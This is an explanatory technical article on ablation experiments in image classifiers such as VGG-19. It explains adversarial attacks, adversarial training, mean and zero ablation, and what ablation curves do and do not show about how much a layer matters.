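# Ablating neurons and directions to test which layers of an image classifier matter for clean and adversarial accuracy

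## Image classifiers, adversarial attacks and what it means for a layer to matter

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of simple calculations grouped into layers. Training on labelled pictures determines a network's numerical settings, called weights. These networks do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make them wrong on almost every picture by changing every pixel by an amount that a person would hardly notice.

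Ablation is one way to look for the layers that make an image classifier vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A researcher silences part of a layer, by fixing its output at a value that no longer depends on the picture, and measures how many more mistakes the network makes. In 2020 and 2021 a group at Yale University did this layer by layer to the network VGG-19, and accuracy under attack fell steeply for some layers and slowly for others. A layer can matter in several senses, so a steep fall does not by itself show that the layer is vulnerable. Distinguishing these senses takes some knowledge of how the networks and the attacks work.

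### From pixels to a label

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels enters the network as 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a new grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and each filter in the next layer runs over all of their feature maps at once.

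Two operations usually follow each convolution. Batch normalisation rescales every feature map using an average and a spread from the training pictures, then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. After some of these steps, a pooling layer, which has no weights, shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. At the end, a fully connected layer computes one weighted sum per category from all the remaining numbers, and the category with the highest sum is the network's output.

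A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given image. A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of that output, though in convolutional networks many researchers use "neuron" to mean a whole feature map. The two definitions give very different counts. For a 32×32 image, the first layer of VGG-19 has 64 feature maps but 65,536 activations.

A layer with $n$ units turns each picture into a point in an $n$-dimensional activation space, with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is either a single unit or a weighted combination of units. If $a$ is the list of activations and $v$ the list of weights, the activation along the direction is $v\cdot a=\sum_i v_i a_i$. A combination can carry information that no single unit shows. For example, two units might each give overlapping values for cats and dogs, while the difference between those values separates the animals cleanly. The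 two VGG-19 studies use "direction" more narrowly. In both *QUANOS* (Panda, 2020), which presents a method for storing different layers at different numerical precision, and *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (Sterneck, Moitra and Panda, 2021), removing a "single direction" means removing the activation of a neuron.

In a plain chain, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Residual networks, or ResNets, add skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers and add it back in further on. If a researcher ablates a plain chain by silencing all of one layer, every picture yields the same final output, because information from the pixels has no other route to the answer. A skip connection around the silenced layer provides another route, so the output can still depend on the picture.

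### How an attacker alters a picture

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated type and strength. The same network can score 60% under one attack and zero under another, so the figure is of little use without those two details.

The attacks in this field mostly assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's weights. Training and attacking then rely on the same quantity, the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the picture $x$ a low probability of belonging to its true category $y$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed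 in 2014:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 3,072 input numbers, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and moves every number up or down by exactly epsilon ($\epsilon$), the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. For small changes, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at input number $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change there. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, this sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ is $\epsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$, which gives a rise of $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Although none of the individual changes is visible, thousands of them together can raise the loss enough to change the predicted class.

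The most common epsilon for small pictures is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour in 256 levels, so this lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels.

FGSM treats the loss as a straight line over the whole distance $\epsilon$, which becomes a poor approximation as $\epsilon$ grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. In the notation of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with the symbols above, step $t$ is

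$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta^{t-1}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t-1},\,y)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal S=\{\delta : |\delta_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\delta^0$ is a small random change. The projection $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}$ moves any value that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. The attacked picture is $x+\delta^t$. Panda used seven steps of 2/255, while twenty steps of that size are common now.

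### Adversarial training and the current test

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst allowed change to a picture. The outer minimum is training, which searches for weights that keep the average harm from these worst changes small. In practice, an algorithm runs about ten steps of PGD on each training picture before it updates the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an update then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

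The effect is large on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network from 2018 has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% adversarial accuracy. This loss of clean accuracy is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures. The gap was 7.9 points for the 41 with an exact match in design.

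RobustBench measures adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and increase different losses. FAB also follows gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead tries changes and checks the network's output, up to 5,000 times per picture. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks. Croce and Hein combined them because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different pictures. AutoAttack at 8/255 is still the usual CIFAR-10 test in 2026. For example, the evaluation in *CARD* (2026) uses it alongside FGSM and 20-step PGD at the same epsilon.

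The best entry on the leaderboard in April 2026 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% adversarial and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an extra operation to that network and reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, which is why Bunzel lists it first. But under an attack adapted to the extra operation, it falls to 73.10%, slightly below the network without it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% after replacing the last step of a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, but under a different attack procedure, so the figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that bigger networks and more data would raise adversarial accuracy to a plateau near 90%, and that people would do no better, because the attack leaves about a tenth of the pictures no longer looking like their original category.

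An ordinary network's accuracy under AutoAttack is already close to zero, so ablation can hardly lower it. Sterneck and colleagues ablated an ordinary VGG-19 and tested it with FGSM, a single-step attack, at an epsilon of 0.3. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, that is more than nine times the present standard limit. Their attack therefore allowed much larger changes to the image than AutoAttack does at the standard limit, but searched for them much less thoroughly.

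### The VGG-19 network

VGG-19 is a chain of layers without skip connections. The 19 in its name counts the layers with weights in the original version for large photographs, which has sixteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The CIFAR-10 version in pytorch-cifar, the public code collection from which Panda took the models, keeps the sixteen convolutional layers and five pooling layers but ends in a single fully connected layer. All the filters are three by three, and batch normalisation and ReLU follow each convolution.

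| Convolutional layers, counted alone | Numbering that also counts pooling (P) | Channels per layer | Grid | Separate numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1, 2, P | 64 | 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| 3–4 | 4, 5, P | 128 | 16 × 16 | 32,768 |
| 5–8 | 7, 8, 9, 10, P | 256 | 8 × 8 | 16,384 |
| 9–12 | 12, 13, 14, 15, P | 512 | 4 × 4 | 8,192 |
| 13–16 | 17, 18, 19, 20, P | 512 | 2 × 2 | 2,048 |

The grid sizes are for the convolutional layers, before the pooling layer at the end of each row halves them. The last pooling layer leaves 512 numbers for the final sums.

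Panda labels the layers 1, 2, P, 4, 5 and so on, as in the second column, so "layer 7" is the fifth convolution. Sterneck and colleagues evidently count the same way, since they discuss layers 18 to 20 and there are only 16 convolutions. Panda's table of the precision of each convolutional layer in VGG-19 has seventeen entries, one too many, which makes it hard to match them to particular layers.

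### Three meanings of "this layer matters"

Saying that layer 7 matters may mean that later layers use information from it and that the network makes more mistakes when that information is gone. Ablation tests this directly. Researchers studying generalisation, a network's ability to classify pictures it did not see in training, used the test in 2018. Panda applied it to accuracy under attack in 2020.

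The claim may instead be that an attack disturbs layer 7 more than other layers. A researcher can check this without ablating anything, by comparing the network's activations on a clean image and its attacked version. Panda's measure of the difference is Adversarial Noise Sensitivity (ANS). A layer can have a high ANS and still have little influence on the output, if its activations move along directions that later layers hardly use. A layer with a low ANS can also matter a lot, because even a small change does great damage along a direction that strongly affects the output. Sterneck and colleagues found that ANS was high in layers 18 to 20 of VGG-19, but ablation there generally left accuracy unchanged.

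In a third sense, the useful one for an engineer, layer 7 matters if changing it would make the network more robust. Neither ablation nor ANS can establish this alone, because the claim is about the network after the change. Testing it requires building that network and attacking it.

Panda did this with QUANOS, which gives each layer fewer bits of precision the higher its ANS. Starting from 16 bits, a layer with an ANS of 0.4 keeps 10 bits and a layer with 0.7 keeps 5. The resulting VGG-19 averaged 4.95 bits per layer. It was about 10 percentage points more robust under FGSM and about 15 under PGD than a network with 5 bits in every layer, at nearly the same clean accuracy (90.7% against 90.5%). Since the average precision was about the same, the gain must come from the uneven distribution of bits. This doesn't show that the high-ANS layers were the right ones to make coarse, because Panda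 compared QUANOS only with uniform precision. Shuffling the same set of precisions among the layers would test that. Coarse rounding can also spoil the gradients that an attacker relies on, and Panda's stated aim was to disrupt their flow. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect a weaker attack, as happened with MeanSparse.

Wang's experiment also separates the meanings of "matter". Wang froze the earlier layers of trained robust networks and replaced only the final step, so that the category depends on distances to typical examples of each class instead of on weighted sums. Any given picture, clean or attacked, therefore produces the same activations in the earlier layers as before. For the strongest network, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 76.4% under Wang's attack procedure, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. If the gain holds up under other attacks,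 a network can become more robust without any change in how its earlier layers respond to a given picture, and ranking those layers by ANS would not have identified the final step as the source of the improvement.

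## What it means to ablate a neuron or a direction

Let $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ be the list of activations in a layer. Ablating unit $i$ to a constant $c$ means setting $a_i=c$ for every picture and leaving the other activations in the list unchanged. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered list as usual. The constant is most often zero ("zero ablation") or the unit's average activation over a set of reference pictures ("mean ablation").

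The same operation works on a direction that combines several units. Let $v$ be the direction's list of weights, scaled to length one so that $\sum_i v_i^2=1$. Removing the activation along it, $a\cdot v$, gives

$$a' = a-(a\cdot v)\,v$$

After the removal, $a'\cdot v=0$ for every picture, and the part of $a$ at right angles to $v$ is unchanged. Setting the component along $v$ to a constant $c$ instead of zero gives $a'=a+(c-a\cdot v)\,v$. If $v$ has a 1 for unit $i$ and zeros elsewhere, this sets $a_i$ to $c$, so ablating a unit is a special case of ablating a direction.

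### A worked example with three units

Suppose a layer has three units, and the network computes the score $s=2a_1+a_2-a_3-6$ from their activations. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A cat picture produces the activations (4, 3, 1) and a dog picture produces (2, 1, 3). With these two pictures as the reference set, the mean activations are (3, 2, 2).

| Intervention | Cat picture | Score | Dog picture | Score |
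|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 1) | 4 | (2, 1, 3) | −4 |
| Unit 1 set to zero | (0, 3, 1) | −4 | (0, 1, 3) | −8 |
| Unit 1 set to its mean, 3 | (3, 3, 1) | 2 | (3, 1, 3) | −2 |
| Direction $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$ removed | (4, 2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2, 2) | −2 |
| Direction $(2,1,-1)/\sqrt6$ removed | (0.67, 1.33, 2.67) | −6 | (1.33, 0.67, 3.33) | −6 |

Setting unit 1 to zero makes the classifier label the cat picture "dog", but setting it to its mean leaves both answers correct. Unit 1 carries no information about the picture in either case, so missing information cannot explain the mistake. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, splits a component's output into its mean and its variation around that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. For the cat picture, unit 1's activation of 4 is a mean of 3 plus a variation of 1. The unit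 has a weight of 2 in the score, so removing the variation lowers the score by 2 points and removing the mean lowers it by another 6. Any constant between 2 and 4 would have kept both answers correct.

Removing the direction $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$ erases the difference between units 2 and 3 but keeps their sum. Both answers stay right because unit 1 still separates the animals. The direction $(2,1,-1)/\sqrt6$ is parallel to the score's weights, so removing it gives every picture a score of −6. Holding the component along that direction at another constant would change the shared score, but the two pictures would still get the same answer. The score depends only on this component, even though mean ablation of any single unit leaves both answers right.

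### Choosing what to silence

In a convolutional network, the researcher must decide whether a unit is one activation or a whole feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated single units in fully connected networks and whole feature maps in convolutional ones. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-19, which takes 32-by-32 images, a tenth of the units is either about six feature maps or about 6,550 activations. If the researcher zeroes those 6,550 activations at random, each map keeps about nine-tenths of its values but gains a speckled pattern that no real image produces. The percentage of units ablated is therefore not comparable between the two methods.

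A unit can be ablated by fixing its activation or by changing its weights. Morcos and colleagues fixed the activations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set a unit's weights to zero, along with its bias, the constant added to its weighted sum. In a network without batch normalisation, this has the same effect as fixing the activation at zero, because the sum is zero and ReLU leaves it at zero. If batch normalisation is applied between the sum and ReLU, it turns the zero into roughly $\beta-\gamma\mu/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored average and spread and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The unit's output is still constant, but it may not be zero.

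In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) zeroed the weights and biases of filters in a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which they describe as eliminating the filter's activation. Unless they also altered the normalisation step, it may have turned some of those filters' zero outputs into positive constants. Zeroing only some of a unit's weights is a different intervention, because the unit's output still depends on the image.

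When a researcher silences many units, the order matters too. Morcos and colleagues silenced growing shares of units in ten random orders and averaged the results. A ranked order instead starts with the units whose loss does the most damage. Zhou and colleagues found that silencing ten units chosen to hurt one category cut its accuracy by more than 40%, while silencing a random set had almost no effect. Meyes and colleagues silenced groups of filters with similar weights. If similar filters carry similar information, this removes near-copies together, while a random draw would probably leave some in place.

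Ablation also differs from pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a network to make it smaller and usually train what is left. Ablation tests how the network uses its units now, while accuracy after retraining depends on what the remaining units can learn. A layer that looks critical in an ablation experiment can therefore look nearly dispensable in a pruning experiment. Meyes and colleagues silenced filters in the two VGG-19 layers where ablation did the most damage and measured accuracy before and after retraining, counting an answer as correct if the true category was among the network's top five. After they silenced 25% of a layer's filters, one pass through the training images brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. After repeated rounds had silenced about 80% of the filters, retraining still brought accuracy to within four points.

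### Why the constant matters

Morcos and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They set a growing share of the feature maps to zero or to each map's mean, computed separately for each position in the map. Mean ablation reduced performance significantly more, so they used zero ablation in all their other experiments.

This is the reverse of the worked example, probably because of ReLU. After ReLU, a feature map for wheels is zero at most positions in most pictures, so training has fitted the later layers to that value. Suppose the map's value at some position is 10 in a tenth of the pictures and zero in the rest. Its mean there is 1, a value it never takes in a real picture. Fixing many maps at their means gives the later layers a weak signal for every one of those features at every position. Morcos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

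Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a general account of why the constant matters. Replacing an activation can do harm by deletion, which removes information about the picture. It can also do harm by what they call spoofing, in which the new value acts as false information. The later layers may then treat the picture as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson choose the constant that does the least damage:

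$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(M(x,c),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact network's output for the picture or text $x$, $M(x,c)$ is its output with the component held at $c$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No method that ignores $x$ can do less damage by this measure than holding the component at the best constant $c$. Resample ablation, for example, replaces the activation with the component's value on another random input. Its damage is an average over the values it draws, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant.

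Since all these methods delete the same information, any damage beyond the minimum comes from the replacement value, an effect called spoofing. Li and Janson measured this excess damage in GPT-2-small, a language model, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing caused about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The proportions could be quite different in an image classifier with ReLU, where neurons often output zero anyway.

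Dropout sets random units to zero during training, which makes zero a neutral value by design. But it also trains the network to spread the same information over several units, so ablation does less damage partly because of how the network was trained.

### Batch normalisation after ablation

At test time, batch normalisation uses means and variances computed on the intact network. Ablation changes the sums that reach the next normalisation step, so the stored values no longer match them. If a unit has mean $m$ and enters the next layer's sum with weight $w$, zero ablation shifts the mean of that sum by $-wm$. Mean ablation leaves the mean unchanged and changes only the variance. By this argument mean ablation should be less damaging, so the mismatch does not explain why Morcos and colleagues found it more damaging.

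The mismatch can be large. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) set the smallest weights of a trained network to zero without retraining. Removing 80% of the weights lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.57% to 54.01%. Recomputing only the stored averages and spreads, from 50 batches of training pictures, raised it to 78.50%. With 90% of the weights removed, the same recomputation raised accuracy from 11.79% to 49.16%. Much of the loss therefore came from outdated statistics rather than lost information. Saikumar and Varghese removed weights throughout the network, so the mismatch built up from layer to layer. Ablating a single layer should cause less of it.

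Outdated statistics can also distort comparisons between networks. In *EagleEye*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed whole filters from MobileNet, a compact image classifier, in many different proportions. With the old statistics, accuracy straight after the removal poorly predicted which versions would do best after retraining. Recomputing the statistics improved the prediction. But recomputing them also adapts the remaining layers to the removal, so the result lies somewhere between plain ablation and retraining.

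### Evidence from newer vision models

In vision transformers, setting activations to zero can lower accuracy more than replacing them with their means. These networks cut a picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Some also have "register" tokens, which belong to no patch and hold information about the whole picture. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the registers after every block of layers. In the smaller DINOv3 model they tested, setting the registers to zero cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy was 62.1% when they replaced the registers with their means, and 62.0% when they used either random noise with the same mean and spread or registers from other pictures.

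For this task, the registers evidently had to hold plausible values, but not values specific to the image. Mean ablation can still reveal a dependence on image content. When Parodi and colleagues applied it to the token used to predict the category, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 categories.

Even mean ablation disturbs a network in ways unrelated to the information it removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) introduces a control for this. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar x$ is the same as adding $\bar x-x$ to the output. The control shuffles the channels of $\bar x-x$ before adding it, so the disturbance has the same size and location but no longer matches what the block computed. Kousar and Zia ran both versions on 50,000 ImageNet images.

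In the smallest MambaVision network, mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled control lowered it by almost exactly the same amount (the 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points). In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control in some layers, but in the first layer it lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the control. A fall in accuracy after ablation may therefore reflect lost information in one network and sensitivity to any disturbance at that location in another. Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation, which ranked the 12 blocks in almost the same order as mean ablation but often lowered accuracy more. This is consistent with the larger change it makes to activations. The difference between two independent activations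 has twice the variance of one activation's distance from the mean, so the typical change is about $\sqrt2$ times as large.

Measuring adversarial accuracy with mean ablation, unlike with zero ablation, also requires choosing whether to compute a unit's mean over clean or attacked images, since the two means can differ.

### Are single units special directions?

A layer with $n$ units has $n$ single-unit directions and infinitely many others. The direction along which an attack moves the activations need not line up with any unit. If a layer's output went straight into another weighted sum, the single-unit directions would not be special, because the next layer's weights could compensate for any rotation of the activation space. ReLU makes them special because it acts on each unit separately, so it gives a different result after a rotation.

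Zhou and colleagues tested whether units matter more than random directions in two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18. They applied a random rotation to a late layer's activations, set one coordinate of the result to zero and reversed the rotation. This is the same as removing one random direction $v$ from the activations $a$ with the formula $a-(a\cdot v)v$. The rotation alone does not change the network's output, because reversing it restores the original activations. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the squares of $a\cdot v$ add up to the same total as the squares of the single activations. Removing a random direction therefore removes as much squared activation, on average, as removing a unit, so size does not bias the comparison on average.

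Silencing a single unit hurt accuracy on the worst-affected category more than removing a random direction did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that Zhou and colleagues magnified the scale of those graphs a thousandfold to make it visible. In these two networks, single units differ from random directions mainly in how much they matter for particular categories. Zhou and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, so their test doesn't show how units and random directions compare when a researcher removes a large share of a layer.

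Morcos and colleagues approached random directions differently, by adding noise to all units at once:

$$a'_i = a_i + \lambda\, s_i\, \xi_i$$

Here $\xi_i$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, $s_i$ is the spread of unit $i$ over the training pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. Each draw pushes the activations in a new random direction. Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. As the noise grew, the memorising networks lost accuracy on their training pictures sooner, both in a small network for handwritten digits and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The memorising networks were also more fragile when Morcos and colleagues silenced single units, so their fragility is not specific to disturbances along single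 units.

The noise experiment disturbs every unit at once, and the original activation is still present under the noise, so information about the picture continues to reach the later layers. The experiment therefore does not measure how much any one direction contributes.

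## What steep and gradual ablation curves measure

To draw an ablation curve for a layer, a researcher silences its units a random tenth at a time until all are silenced, measuring accuracy on clean images after each step without retraining the network. The curve plots accuracy, averaged over several random orders, against the share of units silenced.

The area under the curve condenses it to one number. If $A(f)$ is the accuracy after a share $f$ of the units has gone, the area is

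$$\int_0^1 A(f)\,df$$

which is the average accuracy over all amounts of ablation. *AL2* (2020), which proposes a new training method for classifiers, compared areas with and without the method. The area was larger with it even at a stage of training where the two networks performed about equally well when intact.

The area under an ablation curve doesn't capture the curve's shape. A curve that falls in a straight line from 90% to 10% accuracy has an area of 0.5, and so does one that stays at 90% until half the units are ablated and then drops to 10% at once.

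### Where the curve ends

Silencing a whole layer of a network without skip connections makes the network give every image the same label. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so accuracy is then exactly 10%.

This holds for every layer of the chain, whatever the layer does. The ablation curves of the sixteen convolutional layers in a VGG-19 therefore have the same starting accuracy and the same final accuracy. They can differ only between those endpoints, so a fall to 10% at full ablation is not evidence that one layer matters more than another.

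With skip connections, the end of the curve, where a block is fully silenced, becomes informative because it depends on how much the block adds to what the skip connection already carries. A residual block with input $x$ outputs $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is the block's own layers, so silencing $g$ still lets $x$ through. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) removed blocks from a 54-block residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Removing any one block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the feature maps, where the effect was modest. With ten random blocks removed, the network still classified about 80% of the images correctly. Veit and colleagues explain this by counting the routes from input to output. Each block doubles the number of routes, so removing one leaves half of them intact.

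Veit and colleagues deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, and each deletion reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting a layer differs from silencing it because the next layer still receives the output of the layer before the gap. That output contains information about the picture, but in a form that the next layer's weights do not fit. Accuracy falls to chance because of this mismatch, not because all the information is lost.

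### How spare copies flatten a curve

A simple model shows how redundancy can shape the curve between its two ends. Suppose $r$ units in a layer carry identical copies of each feature, such as "wheel" or "fur", and later layers need only one working copy. If we silence each unit independently with probability $f$, the layer loses a given feature only when we silence all $r$ copies, which happens with probability $f^r$. If we instead silence exactly a fraction $f$ of the units in a finite layer, the probability is slightly lower.

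| Share of units ablated | Chance of losing a feature, 1 copy | 4 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To turn this into an accuracy curve, assume that accuracy above chance falls in proportion to the features lost. With $A_0$ for the intact accuracy and $c$ for chance,

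$$A(f)=c+(A_0-c)(1-f^r)$$

For a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy, ablating half the layer then leaves 50% accuracy with one copy per feature, 85% with four and 89.9% with ten. On a scale where chance is 0 and the intact network's accuracy is 1, the area under the ablation curve is $r/(r+1)$ for $r$ copies per feature, which gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.91 for these three cases.

The network depends on the layer equally in all three cases, because without it the network gives every picture the same answer. A gradual curve can therefore result from spare copies within the layer, even when the layer is important.

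The curve's shape also depends on how many features a correct answer needs. If a fraction $f$ of the units is ablated, each feature has $r$ copies, and a correct answer needs $k$ different features at once, the chance that all of them survive is $(1-f^r)^k$. Suppose one layer has four copies of each feature and needs twenty features per answer, while another has no spare copies but needs only one feature per answer. Ablating a tenth of the units preserves 99.8% of the correct answers in the first layer and 90% in the second. Ablating half preserves 28% in the first and 50% in the second. The two curves cross, so which layer looks more important depends on how much the researcher ablates.

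### Do trained networks contain copies?

There is good evidence that the last hidden layer of wide networks contains redundant copies, each made up of a group of units. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the 512 units in that layer of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and set the rest to zero. Accuracy on the training images stayed close to 100% with about four-fifths of the layer ablated, leaving about 100 units, though error on test images rose as the subset shrank.

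Doimo and colleagues also found that weighted sums of the remaining activations could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly, and that the small errors behaved like independent noise. Any hundred or so units therefore held nearly the same information as any other hundred. Even very wide layers developed these copies only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network classified every training picture correctly.

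Another test is to silence units in pairs. If two units carry the same feature, silencing either one should do little harm, but silencing both should do a lot. In 2019 Meyes and colleagues tried this on a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits and had 20 units in its first hidden layer. Silencing some pairs did more damage than the two single ablations added together. With one pair silenced, the network misclassified more than half of the pictures of one digit that it had classified correctly with either unit silenced alone.

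Units can also be copies of each other without making the network robust to ablation. Suppose two units always have the same activation $u$, and the next layer gives them weights of 6 and −4. Together they contribute $2u$. The second unit adds no information, but silencing it triples the contribution to $6u$. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar construction to distinguish redundant units, whose activations are weighted sums of other units' activations, from prunable units, which a researcher can remove without changing the output much.

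Casper and colleagues varied the width of AlexNet and counted how many predicted labels stayed the same after random ablation. With one method of random weight initialization, wider networks kept many more of their labels. With another, widening the network improved robustness much less, even though it made the units in the last convolutional layer much more correlated. A steep ablation curve therefore does not rule out units that duplicate one another, although a gradual curve is consistent with them.

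### What the curves revealed about whole networks

The best-known early use of these curves, by Morcos and colleagues in 2018, compared whole networks rather than layers. They plotted accuracy on the training pictures, because a network trained on shuffled labels learns nothing useful for classifying new ones. All the curves therefore began near 100%, and they ended at chance. Accuracy fell sooner in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels, although the order of the curves did not always exactly match the share of labels shuffled. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter.

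The ablation curves cover all the hidden units only in the small network for handwritten digits. In the convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and the residual network for ImageNet, they cover only feature maps in the last three layers, so comparing memorising and generalising networks gives little evidence about the early layers of either kind.

The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images, relative to their training accuracy, withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The 200 networks fell into clusters, which may partly reflect the limited range of solutions that training found. Within the clusters, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve still tended to generalise better.

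In another set of 192 networks, trained with 96 combinations of settings, networks with more gradual curves tended to generalise better, and the area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When Morcos and colleagues drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was among the five best for test accuracy 83% of the time.

Training methods can also change the curve. Dropout encourages redundant copies of each feature, but only enough to withstand the dropout rate used in training. In the model above, four copies per feature would keep the chance of losing a feature below 1% at 30% dropout, but the chance would be 41% at 80% ablation. Morcos and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that had memorised shuffled labels. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share dropped in training,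 then lost it much faster than networks trained on correct labels.

Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation than networks trained without it. If only one of two networks uses batch normalisation, a difference in the steepness of a layer's curve may therefore come from batch normalisation rather than from the layer's role.

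### Early layers, late layers and the order of ablation

Morcos and colleagues also silenced units one at a time and found that, in all three of their networks, this did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Part of the difference may arise because early layers have fewer feature maps, so each one is a larger share of its layer. The first layer of their CIFAR-10 network has 64 feature maps and the last has 512. The other two networks also widen with depth.

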